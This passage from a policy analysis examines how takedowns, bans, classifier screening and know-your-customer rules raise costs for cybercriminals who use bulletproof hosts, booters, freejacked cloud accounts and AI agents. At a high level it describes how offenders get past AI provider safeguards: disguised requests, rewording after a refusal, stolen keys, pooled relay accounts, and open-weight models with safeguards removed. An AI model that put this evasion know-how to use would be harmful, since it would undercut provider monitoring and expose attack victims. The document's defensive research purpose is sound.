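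Customers got little protection for their money. They paid in advance and received no refund if the hosting company shut the server down. Some had to pay MaxiDed an "abuse fee", $300 in one case, to get a suspended server back.

They coped by renting for short periods. The riskiest servers had a median lease of 31 days, and hosting companies shut down 19 per cent of them early, with a median loss of six days. At the median price of $174 a month, a shutdown cost the customer about $34 in lost rent. Averaged over all leases, that is about $6, or less than 4 per cent of the rent. The customer also had to set up a new server, but shutting down servers one at a time was a weak deterrent.

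Noroozian and colleagues suggest replacing the word "bulletproof" with "agile abuse enabler", because such a host mainly makes it cheap to start again.

MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over seven years but made only about $280,000, before paying for staff, offices and equipment. Its owners earned much more from DepFile, a file-sharing service whose content included child sexual abuse material. DepFile made almost $4.4 million and used MaxiDed's servers for free.

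MaxiDed's profits were low partly because it offered more servers than customers wanted. Its merchants listed nearly 15,000 packages that allowed abuse but sold only about a fifth of them. The surplus also made the supply hard to cut off. Fifteen hosting companies supplied half of the abuse-friendly servers that customers bought, but merchants could have replaced them with any of several hundred others.

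Raising MaxiDed's costs might have worked better, since a 9 per cent increase in its recorded costs would have wiped out its profit. Payment companies could once have applied this kind of pressure, and PayPal did become much harder for MaxiDed to use in 2015. But by then MaxiDed also accepted Bitcoin, and it added eight more cryptocurrencies around the end of 2017.

### The return of spam after McColo

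An older host, McColo, shows what can happen when criminals depend on a single supplier. According to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009), McColo housed the control servers of botnets that sent more than 75 per cent of the world's spam. In November 2008, the companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off. The computers in the botnets remained infected but no longer received instructions.

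Spamhaus, which tracks spammers, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60 per cent. Other estimates ranged from 5 to 90 per cent, probably in part because some people counted only the spam that got through filters. McColo got back online through another carrier and its botnets immediately started sending spam again, but the carrier disconnected it within hours.

Spam began to rise again two weeks after McColo was shut down and took four months to return to its earlier level. The shutdown had also removed much of the spam that was easiest to block. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009), a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, found that at one British internet provider, spam from blacklisted addresses fell by more than spam as a whole, so the blacklists became less useful. People whose filters already used blacklists probably noticed less improvement than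 the fall in total spam suggests.

### Seizing booters

Researchers have better measurements for booters, which sell flooding attacks, because they run decoy machines that record many of the attacks. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues compared the number of attacks after each police action with the number expected from the existing trend and the time of year.

Closing a place to advertise had one of the longest-lasting effects on booter attacks. In October 2016, after a call from an FBI agent, the owner of HackForums closed the forum's booter section and banned booter adverts. Attacks fell by 30 per cent for 13 weeks, although the forum could not take the booters themselves offline. Police had arrested the operators of vDOS, a large booter, the month before, which may explain part of the fall.

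Seizures had mixed results. After police seized Webstresser in April 2018, attacks fell by 21 per cent for only three weeks, while attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police. That December, the FBI seized 15 web addresses and announced three arrests, and attacks fell by 32 per cent for ten weeks. The operation closed two of the three largest booters, and the third took about 60 per cent of the market as it recovered.

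In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied a larger campaign that began in December 2022, when police seized 48 booters, about half of those operating. Twenty-five came back, with a median delay of 19 hours. Their new sites attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the old ones, but attacks worldwide fell by only 20 to 40 per cent, for at most six weeks. Attacks often dip around Christmas, so the seizures may have achieved even less. In May 2023, police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, and the number of attacks did not change significantly.

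The table gives the size of each fall multiplied by its duration, which is roughly the number of weeks of ordinary activity that the action prevented. The McColo figure is based on the assumption that spam stayed down 60 per cent for two weeks and then recovered at a steady rate.

| Action | Fall | Duration | Activity prevented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| McColo disconnected, 2008 | 60% at first | 4 months | About 6 weeks' worth |
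| HackForums booter section closed, 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 weeks' worth |
| Webstresser seized, 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 weeks' worth |
| FBI seizures and arrests, 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 weeks' worth |
| 48 booters seized, 2022 | 20–40% | Up to 6 weeks | Up to 2.4 weeks' worth |
| 11 booters seized, 2023 | None detected | – | – |

Even the most successful action prevented only about six weeks of activity. The businesses police seized suffered much more than the trade as a whole, because customers could go elsewhere. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks booters reported, survived both rounds of the later campaign.

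Takedowns can still discourage operators. Twenty-three of the 48 booters never returned, and one operator wrote that the income was risky and unsustainable. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), which summarises the study by Vu and colleagues, argues that police should aim to make the market feel permanently unstable, and that it would be a success if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and served only committed criminals. The campaign has continued. Aviatrix, a security company, lists reports of 53 more seized addresses in April 2026 and warning emails to 75,000 people.

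Discouraging customers can be cheap. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while those on American targets kept rising. According to Vu and colleagues, the adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, but the effect disappeared soon after they ended.

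Cutting off a payment method can also drive customers away. Collier and colleagues cite research that found only 11 per cent of PayPal customers of the booter vDOS switched to Bitcoin when they could no longer use PayPal. But vDOS probably remained profitable until the police arrested its operators.

### Sanctions and new company names

Governments can also forbid their citizens and companies to do business with a host, as the United States, Britain and Australia did with the Russian host Media Land in November 2025. Breached.company's *The Bulletproof Fortress* reports that they also named three executives and three sister companies. This should make it harder for the owners to continue under another name.

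Another host, Stark Industries, did continue under another name after the European Union imposed sanctions in May 2025. NameOcean's *When a Rebrand Isn't Enough* describes how Stark's owners transferred the business to a new Dutch company. Researchers compared technical traces of the old and new networks and concluded that they used the same physical servers. Dutch authorities later dismantled the operation. The case suggests that sanctions on a company work poorly if its equipment stays online, but it does not show how much crime the sanctions prevented.

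A host under sanctions also needs other networks to carry its traffic. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* finds that many such networks act against abuse only when legally required, but McColo's carriers cut it off after seeing evidence of what it was doing.

### Mining cryptocurrency on free accounts

Other offenders avoided paying for servers. Several cloud companies let programmers build and test software for free, and from about 2020 people used these services to mine cryptocurrency (earn digital coins by performing calculations). This became known as freejacking.

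The best-documented case is PurpleUrchin, a cryptomining operation. Morin (2022), in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, reports that Sysdig found more than 30 of its accounts on GitHub, 2,000 on the application host Heroku and 900 on a third service. *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, shows that the operation was much larger, with over 130,000 accounts across several companies, including 100,723 on Heroku. At its peak in November 2022, the group opened three to five GitHub accounts every minute.

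Morin estimated that free accounts like those on Heroku could each cost the provider $7 to $10 a month. If each of the group's Heroku accounts had used a full month's allowance, Heroku would have lost between $700,000 and $1 million, though many accounts probably lasted less than a month.

The miners would have gained far less than the providers lost. Sysdig estimated that mining $137 of Monero, a popular cryptocurrency, would have used about $103,000 of GitHub's computing at official prices. The estimate is hypothetical because PurpleUrchin mined less valuable coins, and GitHub's costs would have been lower than its prices. At that rate, a GitHub account with a free allowance worth $15 a month would earn the miner about two cents a month. Even the ten-cent British phone code mentioned earlier would have taken five months to pay for itself.

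Miners could earn more on other free services than on GitHub. LayerCI's *Crypto miners are killing free CI* estimated that a miner who kept a program running on one of them could earn $2.50 a month, and that 60 such programs would bring in a full-time wage in Vietnam. Part of the difference is that GitHub's free allowance covered only about 33 hours a month.

Stolen cloud accounts were also more efficient than free GitHub accounts. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) reports that a group called TeamTNT mined about $8,100 of cryptocurrency on accounts whose owners were billed $430,000. The table compares these figures with the AI resale prices reported earlier.

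| Source of computing | Use | Offender's takings per $100 of computing at official prices |
|---|---|---:|
| Free GitHub accounts | Mining Monero (estimate) | $0.13 |
| Cloud accounts stolen by TeamTNT | Mining cryptocurrency | $1.90 |
| AI accounts pooled by Poison Claude | Reselling model access | $5–15 |

AI credit is therefore worth roughly 40 to 110 times as much to a reseller as the same value of GitHub computing was to a miner. Miners compete with people who use specialised equipment and cheap electricity, while a reseller competes with the AI provider's price. Measures that made mining unprofitable may not be nearly enough to stop abuse of AI trials.

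### How cloud companies responded

Some companies made free accounts harder to open. From May 2021, GitLab required new free users to provide a valid payment card to use its shared machines, according to The Record's *Crypto mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms*. Card checks did not stop PurpleUrchin. Unit 42 found unpaid bills of up to $190 on PurpleUrchin's accounts at various companies and concluded that the group had used fake or stolen cards.

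Other companies withdrew their free services. Docker (2021) stopped free automated software builds, which it had offered to everyone for seven years, because of a "massive growth" in abuse. In August 2022, Heroku announced in *Next Chapter* that its staff were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse of its free plans. Heroku (2022) told developers that all of these plans would end on 28 November.

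PurpleUrchin's activity on GitHub surged in the same month. Unit 42 thinks the group chose GitHub because accounts were easier to open there. The timing suggests that Heroku's decision may also have pushed the group towards GitHub, though it was already using both services.

Ending a free plan removes the subsidy completely, but honest users lose it too. A milder option for AI companies is to offer less credit.

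Miners have also abused AI platforms. *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked* (Clark, 2023) describes a group that used free online courses to get access to Google's platform for building AI systems, then used its computers to mine cryptocurrency. At the resale prices in the table, selling access to the models would now be far more profitable than mining.

### How well the comparison fits AI agents

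Access to AI agents passes through layers of resellers, much as access to bulletproof servers did. MaxiDed's customers dealt with a marketplace, which dealt with merchants, who rented servers from legitimate companies. A criminal who buys a branded chatbot may likewise be using a relay that draws on pooled accounts at a well-known AI company. In both cases, the company supplying the servers or the AI often doesn't know who the final customer is.

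Unlike MaxiDed's merchants, who paid for their servers and resold them at a markup, AI resellers often sell stolen or free access at a steep discount. A small rise in costs could have ruined MaxiDed, but in the earlier example based on Poison Claude, phone codes could become eight times as expensive before they used up all the revenue. Small increases in the cost of opening accounts are therefore unlikely to close such a reseller. Shrinking trials and cancelling stolen keys quickly should do more, because these measures reduce its supply.

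There are also far fewer suppliers of the most capable models than of servers. An offender banned by a handful of AI companies may lose access to the best models, whereas MaxiDed's merchants could choose from hundreds of adequate hosts. Such bans are less effective when a cheaper model can do the job, as DeepSeek's could for many ARTEX users.

AI companies can also see much more of what their customers do than hosting companies can. The companies behind MaxiDed's servers typically acted after someone complained, usually when the abuse had already reached a victim. An AI company can read the agent's instructions and results, and can sometimes intervene during an attack. A hosted agent depends on its provider at every step, much as McColo's botnets depended on their control servers. But a relay can move to another account within seconds of a ban, while spam took two weeks to begin recovering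 after McColo went offline.

Fast enforcement matters more with agents because an offender may not need access for long. Booters and phishing sites have to stay online to make money, so a takedown always disrupts them. When an ARTEX attacker needs less than three hours to gain privileged access, a ban the next morning may prevent the next attack but comes too late to help that victim.

Moving is also easier for someone who uses an agent than for someone who runs a public service. When police seized a booter, its customers had to find the new address, and most did not. A ransomware group that loses an AI account has no customers to bring along and can switch to another key. Resellers, like booters, can lose customers when they move. The results from HackForums and the Google adverts suggest that closing the places where resellers advertise and warning potential buyers would help. Many of these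 buyers are students and programmers who might prefer to avoid a criminal supplier.

The law may be less effective against AI resellers than it was against booters and MaxiDed. Running a booter is illegal in most countries, and MaxiDed openly advertised servers for abuse. Relay software has legitimate uses, and a reseller with mostly ordinary customers can plausibly deny knowing about the criminal ones. Prosecutors would probably need to show that the accounts were stolen or fraudulently opened. But the large AI companies ban attackers without waiting for a court order, unlike many of the networks that carry traffic for bulletproof hosts.

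### Bulletproof AI hosts

A seller of AI access would count as bulletproof if it knowingly served offenders and helped them continue despite complaints and bans. Storm-2139 comes closest among the sellers described so far, because Microsoft says it sold access for making forbidden content and disguised the requests. It resembled MaxiDed much more than McColo, since it depended on companies that wanted to get rid of it.

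Other resellers meet only part of the definition. Poison Claude's pool of accounts could keep the service running when individual accounts were banned, but selling cheap access does not prove that its operators knew of their customers' crimes. Pillar's marketplace used bulletproof hosting for its website, but most of its models ran on other companies' unprotected servers, which the owners could secure at any time.

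A seller could run open-weight models on machines it controls and ignore every complaint. But it would have to buy or rent expensive processors and compete with resellers who do not pay for their computing. Skilled customers could also rent a machine and run the same model themselves. The seller's business would become more attractive if AI companies made stolen and free access scarce.

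## What bans and model safeguards cost offenders, and where they go instead

An AI company usually starts looking for abuse by screening customers' requests with software. Investigators then link and examine suspicious accounts, and the company bans them and shares what it has learned. Offenders can replace a banned account, move to a provider that checks less, or run an open-weight model without a provider.

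### Screening requests

Classifiers are programs that judge whether a request or a reply looks harmful. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic now uses them on its most capable models to block incoming requests for prohibited work, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. It also uses probes, which look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable and Mythos, its most capable classes of model, among the operations it disrupted up to August 2026. Its safeguards are probably part of the reason. But offenders may also have had less access to those models, and the company can report only the abuse it noticed.

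Screening works best when a single request reveals its purpose. Guru and colleagues gave the espionage group GTG-1002 the highest possible risk score, although it used 30 attack techniques and dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many. The group stood out because its agents chained the techniques together, which a provider can see only by examining many requests together. Anthropic is developing ways to detect such chains.

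Malware development can also look like ordinary programming. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, an advanced malware framework that one person wrote with a paid AI coding product from ByteDance. The developer ran the work like a normal software project, with specifications and a schedule, and had more than 88,000 lines of working code in under a week. Check Point's researchers first thought a team had written it, and discovered the AI's role only because the developer had left planning files exposed.

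A refusal does not necessarily end an operation. In a Russian propaganda campaign in the Central African Republic, the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead and continued until Anthropic removed the account.

Stricter screening hinders security professionals, who test their clients' systems with the same techniques that attackers use. Suppose 10,000 accounts ask a model for help with exploits, and 500 belong to attackers and 9,500 to professionals. A classifier that blocks 90 per cent of the attackers and 10 per cent of the professionals would stop 450 attackers and 950 professionals. Guru and colleagues give no false-positive rate for Anthropic's system, so outsiders cannot tell how realistic this example is. Attackers would also claim that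 their work is authorised, so a provider cannot rely on a customer's word. Anthropic instead sends riskier requests through a programme for verified defenders.

### Linking accounts and investigating them

Offenders who run many accounts often reuse servers, instructions or habits that investigators can use to connect the accounts. In one commercial propaganda operation, about 70 supposedly independent news websites shared hosting, which led Anthropic to a single operator. When a provider bans a group of linked accounts at once, the offender loses the spare ones too.

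Relays mix many customers' requests together, which weakens these links and creates false ones. If a provider closed every account that connected through one relay, it could cut off hundreds of students along with one ransomware group. In Anthropic's propaganda cases, operators also hid behind foreign phone numbers and VPNs, services that conceal where a user is connecting from.

When an offender uses a stolen key, the provider has to notice that a genuine customer's use has changed. This is difficult if the customer is a software company whose own agents already make thousands of requests. Banning the account would also punish the victim, so the provider has to cancel the key and warn its owner. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks.

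Human investigators can follow up tips and piece together an operation whose individual requests look harmless. Anthropic's inquiry into the Central African campaign began with a tip from All Eyes On Wagner, a research project. But investigation takes time, and alerts can go unread. YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an attacker, probably using ARTEX, broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a mostly volunteer group that warns organisations about security holes. The institute's monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes later, but nobody looked at it for more than seven hours, and the attacker stayed inside for about 26 hours. A provider that has a person review alerts before it acts on them risks a similar delay.

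Providers can cancel exposed keys without human review. Fishbein (2026), in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, describes a search for AI keys in files uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. The search found 647 keys, of which about 99.5 per cent no longer worked. Fishbein thinks providers scan VirusTotal for their own keys and cancel them automatically. Many of the files were old, however, so some keys had probably expired or been replaced for other reasons. Thieves can also use session tokens instead of API keys, and KELA's *2026 AI Threat Landscape Report* (2026) counted more than 49,700 active tokens for AI services on dark-web markets.

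### Sharing what the provider learned

After a ban, Anthropic shares internet addresses, domain names and descriptions of the offenders' methods with authorities and other companies. This can help another provider recognise an offender who moves to its service.

Such information goes out of date. In its December 2026 notice on automated attacks, the FBI warns that an address an attacker once used may later belong to a harmless customer, and advises organisations to check before blocking it. Attackers may also change their tools' identifying names after the first reconnaissance. Descriptions of behaviour should stay useful for longer, but they are harder to turn into automatic blocks and more likely to match innocent people.

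### A ban as a tax

A ban only interrupts an offender who can replace the account. If a replacement costs *a* and the offender completes *T* tasks before losing each account, bans add *a/T* to the cost of each task. In the earlier formula for criminal profit, the cost of trying one target rises from *c* to *c* + *a/T*.

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which an agent costs $0.40 per target and 1 per cent of attempts succeed. Without bans, each successful attempt has to bring in $40 for the offender to break even. The lowest account price, $1.24, is the earlier estimate for an American phone verification with an unreliable seller. The other two prices are illustrative.

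| Cost of a new account | Break-even value if banned after 100 targets | After 10 targets | After 1 target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $1.24 | $41 | $52 | $164 |
| $20 | $60 | $240 | $2,040 |
| $200 | $240 | $2,040 | $20,040 |

If faster detection leads the provider to ban a $200 account after 10 targets instead of 100, the break-even value rises from $240 to $2,040. Attacking by hand, at $20 per target, has a break-even value of $2,000, so the earlier ban removes the agent's advantage.

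Cheap accounts cancel this effect. A tenfold fall in the price of an account offsets a tenfold improvement in detection, because only the ratio of *a* to *T* matters. With $1.24 accounts, the agent remains far cheaper than manual work even if the provider bans every account after one target. To remove that advantage, the provider would have to stop enough accounts early that the offender used up 16 for each completed task. Bans that follow a completed task cannot achieve that, but blocking the requests could.

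Real accounts cost more than a phone code. If setting one up takes ten minutes of someone's time at $15 an hour, that adds $2.50, though software can do much of the work. The offender may also lose unused credit when an account is banned. Fishbein also describes middlemen who take cryptocurrency without checking identities and fund accounts at legitimate providers. Providers ban these accounts once they detect abuse, but replacements are cheap, and the payments can be traced only as far as the middleman.

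The faster agents work, the more targets attackers can reach before a provider detects them and bans the account. In the 11-day ARTEX campaign, the attackers targeted about 18 organisations a day. At that pace, losing a $200 account would add about $1 to the cost of each target if the ban came after 11 days, $11 after one day and $264 after one hour. With a $1.24 account, even a ban after one hour would add less than $2 per target.

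The cost of replacing banned accounts matters least to offenders who earn a lot from each victim. By the earlier estimate, a single ransom payment would have earned GTG-2002 about $4,400 when averaged over all the organisations it attacked. A new $200 account for each organisation would have cost less than 5 per cent of that. A ban can still protect a victim if it comes before the attacker has copied the data, although some frameworks save their progress and could resume under another account.

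### From forum experiments to DeepSeek

At the start of 2026, offenders talked about running their own models more than they benefited from it. Check Point Research found forum users of all skill levels trying open-weight models to avoid moderation and bans. At least two of the models they installed dated from 2023. Users estimated that a good set-up would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take 3 to 12 months to train, and they complained that the models invented things. One seller of attack tools called running a model locally "more of a burden than something productive".

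A test by the developers of RAPTOR, an open-source security research framework, supported the seller's view. Leading commercial models reliably wrote exploit code that compiled, for about $0.03 per vulnerability, while locally run models were "often broken". Check Point Research concluded that commercial models were still the productive choice, even for people with openly malicious aims. Check Point's evidence comes mostly from forums, where it thinks the more capable offenders leave few traces.

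By the autumn, attackers were using open-weight models in serious attacks. The FBI had found that ARTEX attackers favoured DeepSeek, and the NCSC had linked cheap open models to attackers' falling costs. KELA reports that offenders are moving from restricted leading models to DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models that they run themselves. Check Point Research's forum study predates ARTEX's release by several months, so its findings and these can both be right.

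Better agent software probably explains part of the change. Faisal reports that Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, said sophisticated agent software can turn accessible open models such as DeepSeek into powerful attack tools.

Espionage groups have made the same move, though they do not show how ordinary criminals behave. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine tasks to AI. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that the group in the 11-day campaign relied mainly on DeepSeek but also used a second commercial model. Google's exploit_agent, described earlier, also combined commercial and locally run models. Offenders evidently do not always give up hosted models when they add open ones.

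ThreatDown found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that their publishers had labelled as free of safeguards. The models were downloaded more than 22 million times in 30 days. These figures show how easy such models are to find, but they are weak evidence of criminal use. Many of the models are probably variants of the same few originals, and one user or automated system can download a model repeatedly. Much of the demand may also come from people who want sexual role-play, as much of the demand for stolen accounts did in 2024.

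### Open models that somebody else hosts

People can use open-weight models without owning a powerful computer, because many companies rent out access to them through an API key, as with any other hosted model. In November 2026 the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre used an outside provider to connect ARTEX to a version of the Chinese model GLM 5.3 whose safety restrictions had been removed.

The agents took over a server running a two-month-old release of GitLab, a program for storing source code, in about 35 minutes and for about €2. In a second test, they defaced a deliberately insecure training website in about a minute for less than €0.20. According to YAC News, the agents struggled to identify the GitLab release, and the 35 minutes began only once they knew the version number. The agency tested one model on two isolated targets with a simple set-up, and counted only the cost of inference.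 It also found that results in real attacks are still mixed.

An offender who uses an open model through an outside provider has switched providers, and the new one could still read the requests and close the account. ARTEX connects to outside providers, so FBI evidence that attackers prefer DeepSeek does not show that they run the model themselves.

Offenders can also use other people's machines without permission. Fishbein and a colleague scanned about 4,500 servers that ran eleven kinds of AI software, and found some of every kind open to anyone. Earlier research had found more than 175,000 exposed servers running one popular program. To show what an offender gives up with each route to a model, Fishbein scores the routes by judgement from 0 to 5, where 5 is best for the offender. Exposed servers get 5 for cost, for how much use they allow and for not refusing requests, but only 3 for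 capability. Leading models paid for through cryptocurrency middlemen get 5 for capability and 2 for not refusing.

### Hosted and self-run agents compared

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. The table compares three ways to use a model.

| | Leading closed model | Open model from an outside provider | Open model on the offender's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
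| Capability | Highest | Some months behind | The same, if the machine is powerful enough |
| Starting cost | An account or a stolen key | An account | $5,000–50,000, by forum estimates |
| Reliability | Best at long tasks, but blocks and bans interrupt them | Depends on the provider and the model | No bans, but the offender has to keep it running |
| Who can see the work | The provider and any reseller | The outside provider, if it looks | No AI company |

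Buying hardware is hard to justify on cost alone. For $5,000, an offender could repeat the Dutch GitLab attack more than 2,000 times through an outside provider, and a $5,000 machine probably could not run a model as large as GLM 5.3. Renting a powerful machine avoids the upfront cost, but the hosting company can close the offender's account.

One machine is also slower than a provider's data centre. ARTEX's planning agents used 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion. A machine that handled 5,000 tokens a second would need more than three days to process that many, or less if its software could reuse earlier work.

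A small difference in reliability can greatly change how often an agent finishes a long task. If a task takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, the agent completes the whole task 61 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent per step, it succeeds only 22 per cent of the time. The weaker model would need almost three times as many attempts, but it would still be cheaper if each attempt costs a tenth as much. Agents can often recover from mistakes, so the real difference may be smaller. Extra attempts are a bigger problem in an attack on one well-defended company, because each failure may alert its staff.

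When offenders run a model privately, no company has a record of their requests. Such records led Anthropic to many of the operations in its reports and allowed it to warn some victims. In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

But the attack itself still leaves traces on the victim's network and on the servers the attacker uses, such as the ARTEX transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered. An offender who stops using stolen keys can also no longer hide in a legitimate customer's traffic.

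### Moving crime or buying time

Offenders' behaviour suggests that the alternatives left to them after a ban are worse, so bans probably do more than move them elsewhere. Prices for stolen accounts at leading AI companies more than doubled in 2026, even though open models were free to download. Much of that demand may come from ordinary users who want cheap access, but GTG-50020 worked hard to reach an unreleased Claude model, and would probably not have done so if an open model had been good enough.

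Open models limit how much bans can cost an offender. Suppose a hosted agent and an open one both cost $0.40 per target, but the hosted agent succeeds 1 per cent of the time and the open one 0.8 per cent. The offender spends $40 per victim with the hosted agent and $50 with the open one, and will switch if bans add more than $0.10 per target. If each account costs $1.24, this happens when the provider bans accounts after about 12 targets. Faster detection would also make the offender switch, but would not raise the cost per victim above $50.

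On harder targets, the open agent might succeed only 0.1 per cent of the time, at a cost of $400 per victim. If the hosted agent still succeeded 1 per cent of the time, bans could add up to $3.60 per target before the offender switched to the open agent, and the hosted agent's cost per victim could rise tenfold to $400. Controls on hosted models are therefore most useful where those models most outperform open ones. This supports Anthropic's decision to put real-time blocking on its most capable models.

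The case that bans hold back the least skilled offenders was stronger at the start of 2026. Forum users who wanted Claude to ignore its safeguards heard that easy methods no longer worked and that new ones were expensive to develop because providers kept closing the accounts. The alternative was to run a model at home, with disappointing results. Since July, beginners have been able to download ARTEX and connect it to a rented open model. The FBI says this framework lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations. Bans still deter people who know only the popular subscription products, but probably fewer of them each month.

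Controls on the leading models also delay offenders' access to similar capabilities, perhaps by some months if the gap between open and closed models stays the same. Anthropic uses part of that time to study what its most capable model can do in an attack before releasing it widely, and software makers can use it to find and fix flaws. Organisations benefit only if they install the fixes. The GitLab release in the Dutch test was two months old and had publicly known flaws, which an open model could already exploit for €2.

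## Know-your-customer rules for compute and model access

A ban is a bigger setback when the account is hard to replace, and know-your-customer (KYC) rules are one way to make new accounts harder to get. These rules require a company to establish who a customer is, and sometimes what the customer is doing, before or while serving them. They also create a record that police can request later. American banks have worked under such rules for decades, and AI companies have begun to apply similar checks to some of their services.

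### Who would do the checking

Three kinds of company could check an offender's identity. A cloud company rents out the machines on which offenders run attack tools or open-weight models. A model company runs the model and answers requests. A reseller sits between the model company and the customer, and may be either a legitimate business, such as Cursor, or an illicit relay.

The table shows what each check would have revealed in some of the cases described earlier, assuming that the offender gave a true identity.

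| Case | Cloud company | Model company | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aur0ra, using a coding assistant | Anyone who rented servers for the group | Cursor, for requests it passed on | The subscriber |
| Poison Claude's pooled accounts | Whoever opened each account with Amazon | Little, since the accounts were Amazon's | The 881 customers, if the seller had asked |
| Lone hacktivist with stolen keys | Anyone who rented servers for the hacker | The keys' owners | No known reseller |
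| ShinyHunters affiliate with ten rented servers | Whoever rented the servers | The victim whose key the affiliate used | No known reseller |
| ARTEX with a rented open model | Anyone who rented servers for the attacker | The account holder, at the company hosting the model | The customer, if there was a reseller |
| Open model on the offender's own machine | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

Stolen keys are the largest gap, because they let a thief skip the checks by using the account of someone who may have passed them all. A cloud company's checks can help here because they cover more than AI. The ShinyHunters affiliate's ten servers searched phone apps with an ordinary scanning program, so a model company would not have seen that part of the operation.

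An illicit reseller has no reason to ask who its customers are, so a law can reach them only indirectly, by making the reseller's supplier responsible for the reseller. Telephone companies face a similar problem with illegal automated calls, which pass through several carriers. KPMG (2026) lists two proposals from the American telecoms regulator, one for know-your-customer requirements against such calls and another called "Know Your Upstream Provider".

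### The American cloud proposal

The United States came closest to a general KYC rule for computing with *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a draft rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. An executive order of 19 January 2021 had directed the department to propose such rules, and the bureau published the draft on 29 January 2024.

*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the proposed rule. The draft covered American companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning processing, storage or other basic computing on which customers can run software they choose. It expressly included free trials. A company that sold only a model's replies would probably have fallen outside this definition, although *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, by the identity-checking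 company VOVE ID, describes the coverage as broader than cloud services.

Cloud companies would have had to work out whether each customer was American, along with anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least a quarter of it. If all of them were American, the rest of the rule would not have applied. An offender with a convincing stolen American identity could therefore have avoided those remaining requirements.

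The company had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address and phone number, and the places where they would use the service. It also had to log the IP addresses they used to manage the account. It had to verify their identity before opening the account and keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used. If verification failed, the company could refuse the customer, or allow restricted use under closer monitoring while it tried again. Each year it had to tell the Commerce Department how many foreign customers' accounts it had been unable to verify.

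Foreign resellers had to run the same checks, and the American supplier had to make sure they did. A supplier that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings had 30 days to end the relationship. This would have given suppliers a reason to scrutinise resellers, but suppliers would first have had to identify them, and public records did not reveal most of the resellers behind MaxiDed's servers.

Companies could also apply for an exemption. To get one, a cloud company had to run a programme that looked for warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity or complaints from victims. It then had to respond to them, for example by accepting only trusted payment methods or closing the account. The Commerce Department would also have considered whether the company helped the police and shared data with other providers.

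This exemption is better suited than the main rule to addressing abuse of AI agents. A stolen account's records look normal, but the thief may use the account differently from its owner.

The public comment period closed in April 2024, and the department seems not to have finalized the rule. AGORA still lists it as proposed, and VOVE ID, writing in 2026, treats the final version as still to come.

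### Thresholds for large computers

Newer American measures have focused on China's access to advanced chips. Export controls restrict the sale of these chips, but a Chinese company could still rent time on them in another country.

The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 for a bill that would let the Commerce Department control such rentals, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group, says the bill closes "a dangerous loophole". PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, a bill tracker, lists it as before the Senate banking committee.

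The department then issued a rule under its existing powers. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Computing is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles.

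Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. A server with eight H100s can run many large open-weight models but would use about 1 per cent of the allowance. The rule also depends on where a company has its headquarters, so it would do little to identify an individual thief.

Rules aimed at training have the same weakness. The 2024 draft included a separate duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Training such a model takes a lot of computing, but the developer does it only once, and anyone can then run the model with far less. The Dutch agency's test attack on GitLab used about €2 of inference. A report on the training of a DeepSeek model would name DeepSeek, but not anyone who later connected the model to ARTEX.

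If governments lowered the thresholds enough to catch a €2 attack, the rules would cover almost every business that uses AI. The identity checks in the 2024 draft avoided this problem because they had no minimum size. A foreign offender who rented one small server or took a free trial would have had to pass them.

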